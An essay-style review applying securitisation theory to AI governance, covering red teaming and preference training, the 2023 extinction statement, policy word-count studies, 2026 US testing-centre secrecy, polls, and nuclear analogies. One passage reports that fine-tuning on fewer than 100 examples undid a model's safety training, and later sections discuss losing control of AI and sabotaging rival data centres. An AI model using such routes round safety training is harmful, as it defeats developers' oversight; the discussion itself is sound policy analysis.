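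Both of these approaches start from what people say. The Paris School, whose best-known member is the French political scientist Didier Bigo, pays more attention to the daily work of security professionals. Police officers, border guards and database managers routinely sort people into safe and dangerous, and over the years their work shapes what everyone else regards as a threat, without anyone making a dramatic speech. Bigo writes of "(in)securitisation" because the professionals who offer protection can also keep people uneasy.

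Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, use Bigo's approach to ask why people believe AI companies that call their language models safe. To train a model to behave, a company typically asks people to rank alternative answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and the company uses its scores to adjust the language model. Testers then try to provoke harmful answers (red teaming). The company retrains the model on what they find and may repeat the cycle several times.

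Spelda and Stritecky argue that this cannot guarantee safety, because the people doing the ranking make mistakes and contradict one another, and the reward model may learn the wrong thing from their rankings. Testing cannot guarantee it either, because there is too much to test. Even a simple program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row has more than a billion paths through it, and a language model accepts any text. They also cite an experiment in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safety training. Companies nevertheless offered the cycle as their answer to public worry about AI. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, adopted red teaming as a way to find harmful capabilities. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the routine itself had changed what officials would accept as safe.

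The technical part of this argument is strong. The political part is weaker, because Spelda and Stritecky show that companies used red teaming and that the order later included it, but not that one led to the other. Officials may have known of nothing better, and Spelda and Stritecky call the outcome "perhaps understandable". The case also doesn't fit the Copenhagen School's definition well, because nobody asked for emergency powers and the red-teaming routine calmed people enough for companies to carry on selling their products. Critics who say that safety testing securitises AI may therefore be objecting to nearly the opposite effect from critics who say that talk of extinction does.

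### The 2023 extinction statement as a speech act

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" is a good test of these definitions.

Most of the statement's signatories are scientists or executives, though a few have held high office, such as Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. In Wæver's 1995 essay, representatives of the state do the securitising, so most of the signatories would not qualify. The 1998 book also counts lobbyists and pressure groups as securitising actors. The signatories have authority because some of them invented the technology or run the companies that build it, but they can only ask others to declare an emergency.

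It is less clear whom they were asking, because the sentence names no audience. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to bring the subject into respectable debate and draw public and international attention to it. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, appealed to the AI industry and to governments around the world. The public can believe the warning and companies can show restraint, but only governments and legislatures can grant emergency powers. The organisers also wanted to encourage discussion, which the usual criticism of securitisation says it prevents.

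Extinction would affect humanity as a whole, so the statement is a candidate for macrosecuritisation, which is securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state. The statement attributes the danger to "AI" and does not mention any enemy, company or country.

A demand for exceptional measures is the hardest part to find in the sentence. "Mitigating" and "risk" belong to Corry's vocabulary of precaution, since mitigation means reducing a risk rather than defeating an enemy. The sentence also makes AI risk only "a" priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas a security problem in Wæver's sense would come before everything else.

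A priority is mainly a claim on attention and money, and governments give priority to cancer research without suspending any rules. There is a case for reading more into the signatories' use of the word. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, hold that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, which would make the signatories' demand very large. Governments have also responded to pandemics with lockdowns, and Hendrycks asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into nuclear risk. But he specified guardrails, institutions and global action, and he praised the world's cooperation on nuclear risk.

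A critic might answer that warning of extinction is already a demand for emergency measures, because nobody would insist on normal procedure if everyone were about to die. By that standard, warnings about asteroids are also securitising moves. Yet NASA has searched for dangerous asteroids for decades on an ordinary budget and without emergency powers. A definition that covers asteroid warnings is too broad to identify the kind of politics that worries critics of the framing.

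A securitising move needs both a threat to survival and a call for extraordinary measures. The statement clearly names such a threat, but it is doubtful that it calls for extraordinary measures, so riskification is probably the better description. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, published two months earlier, came closer to a securitising move because it called on governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories would not pause. Even a moratorium, though, can be ordinary law if a legislature debates and passes it.

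The reception of the statement also looks more like riskification. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention a speech that echoed the warning, given to the European Parliament in September 2023 by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She went on to propose guardrails and an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. She evidently accepted that the danger was worth taking seriously, but she asked for nothing outside normal politics. If another official quoted the same statement to justify secret programmes or rule by decree, that would be a securitising move, whatever the signatories had intended.

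### Objections to the theory

The theory makes success depend on an audience but does little to define that audience. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, made this criticism in 2005. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes a later version by Balzacq, Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, who warn that without criteria for the audience, researchers will find it hard to show that one explanation is better than another. In the Iraq case, for instance, the audience might have been Parliament, the cabinet, the voters or the United States. Roe replied by separating the moral support that a public can give from the formal support of a body with the power to decide. Blair won formal support but had trouble winning moral support.

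This suggests that a workable rule is to look for whoever could have stopped the measure. For AI, that might be a legislature, a court or a company's board. The rule fails if the measure is secret, because people can't approve or refuse something they have never heard of. The Paris School's approach works better in such cases because it doesn't depend on a moment of acceptance.

The Copenhagen School had written about threats to a society's identity as well as to the state. In 1996 Bill McSweeney objected that it treated identities as settled, when people are always remaking them. The same is true of interests, which may change during the argument meant to defend them. Buzan and Wæver replied that people do construct identities, but that some become stable enough for an analyst to treat them as given for a while. Wæver recognised part of the difficulty, writing that society "never speaks,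 it is only there to be spoken for".

The objection has some force against talk of humanity's survival. Humanity has no parliament, and people disagree about what its survival would mean. Some would be content for intelligent machines to succeed us, while others would regard that as the catastrophe to be prevented. Anyone who speaks for humanity is choosing between such views, perhaps without noticing. The objection is weaker when the threat is plain extinction, because most people want to go on living however they define their identity.

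The theory is also better at describing securitisation than at explaining it. A contributor to Duck of Minerva complains that it falls well short of a full causal theory and neglects the contest between rival speakers. The 1998 book's conditions for success were meant to fill this gap, but Stritzel (2007) finds the school's framework often vague and in tension with itself. This limits the theory's use for prediction. If one warning about AI leads to emergency laws and a similar one leads to nothing, the theory provides terms for comparing them but may not explain the difference.

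The most serious complaint about the theory is that it leaves no room for real threats. Wæver writes that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, but he doesn't mean that nothing is dangerous until they do. He points out that environmental harm is unintended and adds that this makes it no less serious. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise say that securitising an issue doesn't imply that it truly endangers a state's survival. Parliament voted for war in Iraq, for example, even though the weapons did not exist, and a theory that covered only responses to real threats could not explain that vote.

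This is a good defence of the theory as a description, but not of the preference for ordinary politics that comes with it. Suppose the mayor of the town below the dam says that the dam will burst by morning and orders the police to clear every house. The theory's account of that night is the same whether the dam is cracked or sound. If the council insisted on a week of hearings first, it would protect people's rights if the dam were sound, but people would drown if it were cracked, so somebody has to inspect the dam to know whether the hearings would be the right choice.

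Securitisation theory can help a researcher establish who called AI a threat to survival, whom they wanted to protect, what they asked for and who agreed. That would be enough to show that a minister had used talk of extinction to get powers that a legislature would otherwise have refused, but not that the minister was lying or that the powers were a mistake. An estimate of the danger, such as Evan Hubinger's, has to be judged on evidence about AI systems and the people trying to control them. The theory also sets no standard for when securitisation is justified, so later scholars such as Rita Floyd have added moral criteria.

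## Has AI been turned into a security issue?

Politicians, scientists and executives often discuss AI in the language of security. It is harder to establish whether governments treat AI as an emergency, and whether anyone with the power to refuse emergency treatment has agreed to it. Most researchers have studied the language, because speeches and reports are public and easy to count.

### Threats and risks in American texts

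Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts: government documents, statements by scientists and think tanks, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took some codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first reading. They then recorded how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

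"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, but it occurred with "regulation" about nine times as often as "threat" did (66 times against 7), and with "militarisation" only about two and a half times as often. "Adversary" occurred with "militarisation" 18 times and with "regulation" once. So people writing about military matters spoke of threats and enemies more readily than people writing about rules, who tended to speak of risks.

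The contrast is clearest between a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

| Share of all codings in the document | National Security Commission on AI | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report, which mentions China 696 times, was coded for militarisation about three times as often as for regulation, while the executive order was coded for regulation nearly thirteen times as often as for militarisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still count the order as security talk, because it singles AI out for special treatment and names national security among the things at stake. They found that only two of the 25 texts treated AI as ordinary politics.

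They suggest that an institution's job shapes its language, which is plausible, since a commission on national security would be expected to discuss armies and rivals. They also note that the documents emphasising threats came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and those emphasising risks mostly from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive. Comparing the commission's text with the executive order can't settle the matter, because the two documents differ in author, date and purpose.

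The 25 texts show that both vocabularies exist in American policy writing, but not how common either is. A larger collection chosen in the same way wouldn't help much, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched departmental websites for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. This method favours documents that discuss danger. It would have excluded an agriculture department plan to monitor crops with AI, even if most official writing about AI were like that.

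The coding also depends on judgement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat language. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and they class it as risk language. Another reader could easily reverse the two labels, since the one-sentence statement names no enemy. The article reports no check on whether two people coding separately would agree.

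Such disagreements are probably common. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI models sorted 883 policy documents by subject. Their classifications differed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security", a distinction that a study of securitisation has to get right.

Other studies offer no firmer evidence. Jakaria, in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, used securitisation theory to analyse 44 academic, policy and media documents. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares people worried about existential risk, people who want faster progress and academic critics of AI, but uses only one founding text from each group. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on AI discourse is still scarce. It mentions one exception, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's analysis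 of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

### The same words in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to go beyond counting words by mapping which words occur near one another. They used official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program slid a 15-term window along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together.

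Common words will often share a window by accident, so Guo and Zhang scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information. Let P(x) be the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x,y) the share that contain both x and y. Then:

NPMI(x,y) = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

Suppose "safety" and "health" each occur in 10% of the windows. If they occurred together only by chance, both would appear in 1% of the windows, and the score would be 0. If 5% of the windows contain both, the score is about 0.54. Words that always occur together score 1.

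Guo and Zhang then joined associated words into a network. They looked for the words with the most links and for words with well-connected neighbours, which they took as a sign of where officials exercise power.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Closest associates of "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
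| Words with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |

The EU, the United States and China all speak of safety and risk, but they regulate AI differently. The EU treats AI much like a medical device, which needs a certificate before anyone can sell it. The United States leaves much of the regulation to the authorities for each sector and treats safety as good engineering. China supervises what AI systems produce to protect social stability. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three are regulating different things under one name, and that cooperation could therefore fail even if everyone wanted it.

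That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which is uneven. In the European texts, "safety" and "health" appear together in 715 windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15. A single occurrence of a word falls within 15 successive windows, so each word seems to occur just once, and the American finding may come from one or two sentences. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese policy merges the two ideas partly because of the language. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that written policy may differ from what officials do every day. Countries with very different legal systems have also agreed on standards for aircraft.

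Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, and ask why the results differ. But certificates, sector regulators and registration are routine administration, and none of the twenty words most closely associated with "safety" in the American texts refers to an enemy or an emergency. Without that assumption, the American and European findings look more like riskification than securitisation.

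Lingevičius (2025) gives more detailed support for this reading in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, which uses policy documents and interviews to study the EU's AI policy between 2018 and 2024. The EU sorted uses of AI by the harm they might do, then relied on standard assessments, expert advice and responsibilities spread across many bodies. Lingevičius calls this riskification, but argues that it still presents AI as something alien that people must keep under control. The policy excludes military uses, so the finding may not hold for Europe's armed forces.

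### Predictions that help to come true

Early in 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that great powers should threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising AI. A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the policy writer Anton Leicht objected to an assumption behind the plan. He complained that many writers took it for granted that security agencies would soon have a leading role in developing AI.

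Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School. For him, AI becomes more securitised whenever AI systems, or decisions about them, move from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment, even if no one declares an emergency or wins over an audience. Securitisation in this sense is a matter of degree, with the wartime Manhattan Project at the most securitised end, energy production somewhere in the middle and the internet near the other end.

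He thinks confident predictions can bring this about. Heads of AI companies and well-known advocates announce that the security agencies will take over. Researchers and campaigners who don't want to be left out recast their own proposals in terms of security. Funders pay for more of this work, and officials hear the same language from every side. People stop asking whether the agencies should take over and start discussing how, although nobody has won the argument that they should.

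At the time of writing, Leicht thought this was still far from happening. Military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the American defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was recruiting leading researchers or buying chips on a huge scale. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian matters. In China, the Communist Party was about as involved with AI laboratories as with carmakers, and much less involved than with the big arms manufacturers.

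Leicht also named several barriers. Investors were already paying for AI, so the state had less reason to step in than it did with the atomic bomb, which might never have existed without government money. Competition between American laboratories kept them ahead of foreign rivals. Armed forces need more reliable systems than offices do, which limited the military value of AI at the time. Taking over laboratories would have been expensive, and the technology executives in Trump's coalition wanted the government to leave their industry alone. Leicht didn't think these barriers were permanent, and accepted that an outside shock could overcome them.

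His evidence that securitisation had not happened is stronger than his evidence that predictions of it were causing it. He shows that several groups had something to gain by predicting securitisation, but not that any official changed course because of those predictions. People may also predict that governments will take an interest in a dangerous technology simply because governments usually do.

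### Institutes, access and secrecy in 2026

One of Leicht's examples was the joke "Quick, rename the safety institute!" In February 2025 Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, but didn't replace it with "security". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026.

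The latest name, "Super Intelligence", follows an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that it would replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must use the new term in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). It now covers AI in general, including systems far less capable than the ones that worried Bostrom. A word count of federal documents would therefore show mentions of superintelligence rising sharply in October 2026, even if officials had become no more afraid of it.

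The centres' resources and work reveal more than their names about whether governments treat AI as a security issue. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. The US government is not funding or staffing the centre as if it thought AI threatened the country's survival.

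Yet secrecy has increased. In June, Hsiao (2026) relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading AI models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials and companies also kept the details of the process confidential, according to Tucker (2026) in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key papers, The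 Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials also began to influence who could use the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which partners got early access to systems with advanced hacking abilities. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now making that choice. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both statements could be true, since the government might influence who gets a model without formally approving its release.

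Control over access is close to what Leicht meant by securitisation. It also weakens his point about low military value, because an AI system that can break into computers is useful to armies and spies. The political and commercial barriers he described have held up better. On the day of the renaming order, the administration also presented an accord with technology companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will check their compliance. A new Super Intelligence Force will coordinate federal policy, but Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes dealings with industry and public groups,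 not a takeover of laboratories.

These events don't show whether Leicht was right about the cause. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the kind of shock he had in mind, but it can't explain the order to stop publishing, which was in the news a month earlier. Possible explanations for the order include the growing hacking abilities of new models, two years of talk about national security, and a wish to spare companies embarrassment. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need the internal papers, some of which the administration is withholding.

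### Worry and consent

Polls give some evidence of whether the public would accept a securitising move. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites that poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of five surveys.

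These results make it hard to maintain that only a few philosophers and executives take the danger seriously. But they don't show how strongly most people feel. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an event they think very unlikely, and a figure that combines "somewhat" with "very" doesn't show how many people gave each answer. People may also think AI is developing too fast because they worry about their jobs or their children's schools, without ever thinking about extinction.

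Worrying about AI also doesn't mean consenting to emergency powers. The questions don't mention secrecy, surveillance or rule by decree, and respondents didn't have to weigh a danger against a loss of liberty. If a pollster asked the 73% whether the president should be able to close a laboratory without going to court, or read AI researchers' private messages, some would agree, but others would find that power more alarming than the laboratory, particularly if they disliked the president. Some people worry about AI because they expect governments to misuse it.

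Even support for a pause isn't consent of this kind, since a legislature can impose a pause by ordinary law, just as countries use ordinary law to take a medicine off the market. Emergency powers usually reduce the public's say, but the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would increase it by making public support a condition of lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence.

The polls suggest that American politicians could find what Paul Roe calls moral support for strong action on AI, but there is less sign of formal support from Congress. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to give the American testing centre a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing. Both are ordinary legislative work, and the question suggests that at least some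 members had not agreed to the secrecy.

Audiences may also disagree with one another. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) discusses American efforts to persuade Europeans that their reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. European politicians might accept the warning while companies that have had good experiences with the equipment resist it.

### Move, audience and practice

Securitising moves have clearly taken place, and the plainest ones concern threats to the nation rather than to humanity. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The commission presented AI development as a race against a rival and proposed an exceptional remedy. In most of their warnings about extinction, scientists call for research, rules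 and cooperation, so these warnings fit riskification better than securitisation.

Some securitising moves ask for exceptional freedom from regulation rather than exceptional state control, so counting only demands for state power would miss them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the American government in 2025 and argues that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

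Audience acceptance remains unproven. Many Americans are worried, but neither the polls nor Congress's actions show agreement to suspend normal rules. Secrecy about the testing framework makes acceptance even harder to judge.

In practice, AI has become partly a security matter, at least in the United States. Officials withhold test results and reportedly help decide who may use powerful models. The Paris School would give these routines more weight than any speech. But private companies still develop the technology, and much of the government's involvement depends on their cooperation. Some proposals would make AI more of a security matter without any emergency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported a call to give AI companies the status that power grids, hospitals and farms already have, with the federal cybersecurity agency in charge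 of protecting them.

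## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

The clearest attempts to securitise AI have presented a nation as under threat, while most warnings about extinction concern all of humanity. The late Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears thought this difference largely determines whether governments reduce a threat to humanity or make it worse. Some critics of the AI race have built on his work. Others think he trusted the word "humanity" too much.

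### Security on a larger scale

For its first decade the Copenhagen School wrote mostly about states and similar groups. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained that it did so because such groups readily come to see one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect individuals or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But they also thought the theory had neglected what happens on a larger scale than the state, and they introduced the idea of macrosecuritisation to describe it.

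The Cold War is the standard example of macrosecuritisation. Leaders on each side said they were defending a way of life that would suit everybody, and they treated smaller quarrels as part of that contest or set them aside. France accepted West Germany as a military ally only ten years after the Second World War, largely because both governments feared the Soviet Union more. Buzan and Wæver also counted the campaign against nuclear weapons, the alarm about climate change and the war on terror as macrosecuritisations.

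A macrosecuritisation doesn't necessarily protect humanity. During the Cold War, defending "the free world" meant building thousands of nuclear weapons that could have killed most of its people.

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed an approach to security policy, also called existential security, with humankind as the referent object. National security protects states. Human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears thought that neither was suited to dangers that people have created and that could destroy civilisation or the species, and that thinking in terms of national security could even increase them. Existential security covers slightly more than existential risk does, because it includes the collapse of a civilisation that might later recover.

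Under this approach, governments would also judge their own policies by the danger they pose to humanity. A defence ministry normally considers whether a new weapon will make its country stronger than a rival. It would also have to consider whether the weapon makes it more likely that everyone dies, including the citizens the ministry is supposed to defend.

No world government can enforce a choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity. In a later paper, Sears compared eight leading states by their capacity to endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change and AI. He concluded that only China, Russia and the United States met his standard, according to *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial page that reprints summaries of his work. Anyone who wants to protect humanity therefore has to persuade the states most able to endanger it.

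### Ten attempts to protect everyone

In his doctoral dissertation, Sears tried to explain why this persuasion so often fails. He used the term "macrosecuritisation failure" for cases in which a credible speaker warns of a threat to all of humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states don't do enough to remove the danger.

He thought two stories compete for the attention of the great powers. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so rivals have to restrain themselves together. In the other, the rival is the threat and the technology helps a state survive it. Which story they accept depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each story's supporters have over their own government, and what political leaders already believe about threats. Macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear the rival more than the common danger.

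Sears looked at ten cases. Four at least partly succeeded: the efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter (the long cold that smoke from burning cities might cause). The other six were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent declarations of a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

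Other scholars would score some of these cases differently. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubts in the tribute *Nathan Sears* that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has ever succeeded. The ten cases also overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate.

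A more serious problem is that the successes may have required little sacrifice. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer at a bearable cost. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States still had nuclear ones. If states restrain themselves when they have little to lose by it, the competing stories may explain less than Sears thought. His definition of failure is also hard to apply to AI, because judging that states did not do enough requires knowing how large the danger was, and nobody knows how large the danger from AI is.

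### The attempt to control the atom

International control of atomic energy is one of three cases Sears studied in detail, along with the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb worried about an arms race before anyone had used it. After the war, part of the American government shared this worry. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to share atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union because he expected an American monopoly to breed suspicion. George Kennan, a diplomat, opposed the idea because he thought Soviet leaders were untrustworthy. In December 1945 the wartime allies nevertheless agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

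The following March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. As Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* describes, it would have had a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. This would have made cheating easier to detect. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to guess whether its purpose was peaceful. The authority would also do its own research so that its staff could recognise new dangers. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose ideas shaped the report, wanted the system to rest on openness and cooperation rather than threats of punishment.

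President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant. He spoke for humanity when he opened the talks on 14 June 1946, telling delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead".

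The terms were less even-handed than the speech. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay about the plan's lessons for AI, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. In July, during the talks, the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

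On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as the New York Herald Tribune reported in an article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote achieved little, because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. Diplomats kept negotiating until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. Five years later governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had much weaker powers.

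The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a later House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which reviews the years from 1944 to 1951, is less favourable. It finds that a danger to humanity's existence can win broad support for radical schemes, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

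Sears thinks the story about protecting the nation won out over the one about protecting humanity in this episode. A simpler account is that Stalin already had a secret bomb programme and seems never to have considered giving it up, while Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for radical measures. If so, no choice of words in New York would have changed the outcome. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that officials take it for granted that sovereign states will last indefinitely, so they tend to treat even nuclear weapons as something the world can live with forever.

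The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is best. But it counts against the idea that speaking for humanity is enough, because Baruch did so while promoting a plan whose order of steps protected the United States.

### How a gamble becomes permanent

Governments could have tried again later, once both sides had enough bombs to frighten them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), by the University of Nottingham political scientist Matthew Rendall, develops Sears's ideas and explains why governments never got rid of the weapons.

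He attributes this partly to timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity, so there was no consensus for drastic measures. By the time they mostly agreed, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early on, when people don't yet know enough about its effects to want to control it.

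The rest of his explanation concerns deterrence. Many people believe that the fear of nuclear weapons prevents major wars, and Rendall accepts that they may be right. But these weapons will make a war far worse if deterrence ever fails.

Some made-up numbers show why politicians might accept that trade-off. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 2.5% chance each year of a major war that kills 50 million people. With nuclear weapons, the chance falls to 0.5% a year, but the war kills 4 billion. The weapons cut the chance of a major war during a president's four-year term from nearly 10% to about 2%, so each president has the same strong reason to keep them. Yet they also raise the average number of deaths from 1.25 million a year to 20 million, and the chance of a nuclear war within a century is about 39%.

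Rendall, in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, argues that if deterrence does work this way, it is unfair to people not yet born, because the living enjoy the peace and the generations after the war have to "pick up the pieces". He also thinks a catastrophic war is almost sure to come eventually. As with the oversight of AI, that depends on the yearly risk not shrinking quickly.

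AI might become locked in by similar steps. A company that releases a slightly more capable system profits at once, and any single release will probably not cause a catastrophe. Rendall borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except that the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The parallel with nuclear weapons is weaker if researchers can align superintelligence permanently, because humanity would then need to survive only a short dangerous period. Rendall suspects that alignment will be slow and messy, and that a solution might not last.

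### AI as a contest between nations

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought that by about 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers, and that huge numbers of them would then speed up progress enough to produce superintelligence soon after. He also thought that a country that built superintelligence even slightly before its rivals might be able to defeat them all, including those with nuclear weapons.

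He concluded that the United States had to win and that laboratories should protect their models from Chinese spies. He predicted that the government would be running some kind of national project by 2027 or 2028. Although he worried about losing control of the systems, he thought a comfortable lead would also help with this, since the Americans could use some of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest. He dismissed proposals to pause AI development in a few words.

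*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats AI as a matter of national security, but it comes close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that a great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it, first through spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it might openly attack the rival's data centres. Because data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, each side can spoil the other's attempt, so neither should make one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would combine it with more chip-making at home and with tight controls to keep AI chips and the files that make up advanced models from terrorists. They reject a new Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite such sabotage.

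Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk, used Sears's theory to criticise Aschenbrenner soon after the essay came out. He counted 31 mentions of national security in it and six of humanity. Only one of its seven uses of the word "existential" clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three described the race with China. In Futerman's view, Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to predict. Once officials believe their country's survival depends on getting superintelligence first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them, and they will see precautions as delays.

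The word counts are weak evidence, since anyone who wants to persuade American officials will mention national security. Futerman's argument about the lead is much better. A lead makes AI safer only if the country that has it is willing to slow down, and a government that has spent years calling the race a matter of survival may be unable to slow down. American scientists went on building the atomic bomb after it was clear that Germany would not have one. In the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap", although the United States was ahead.

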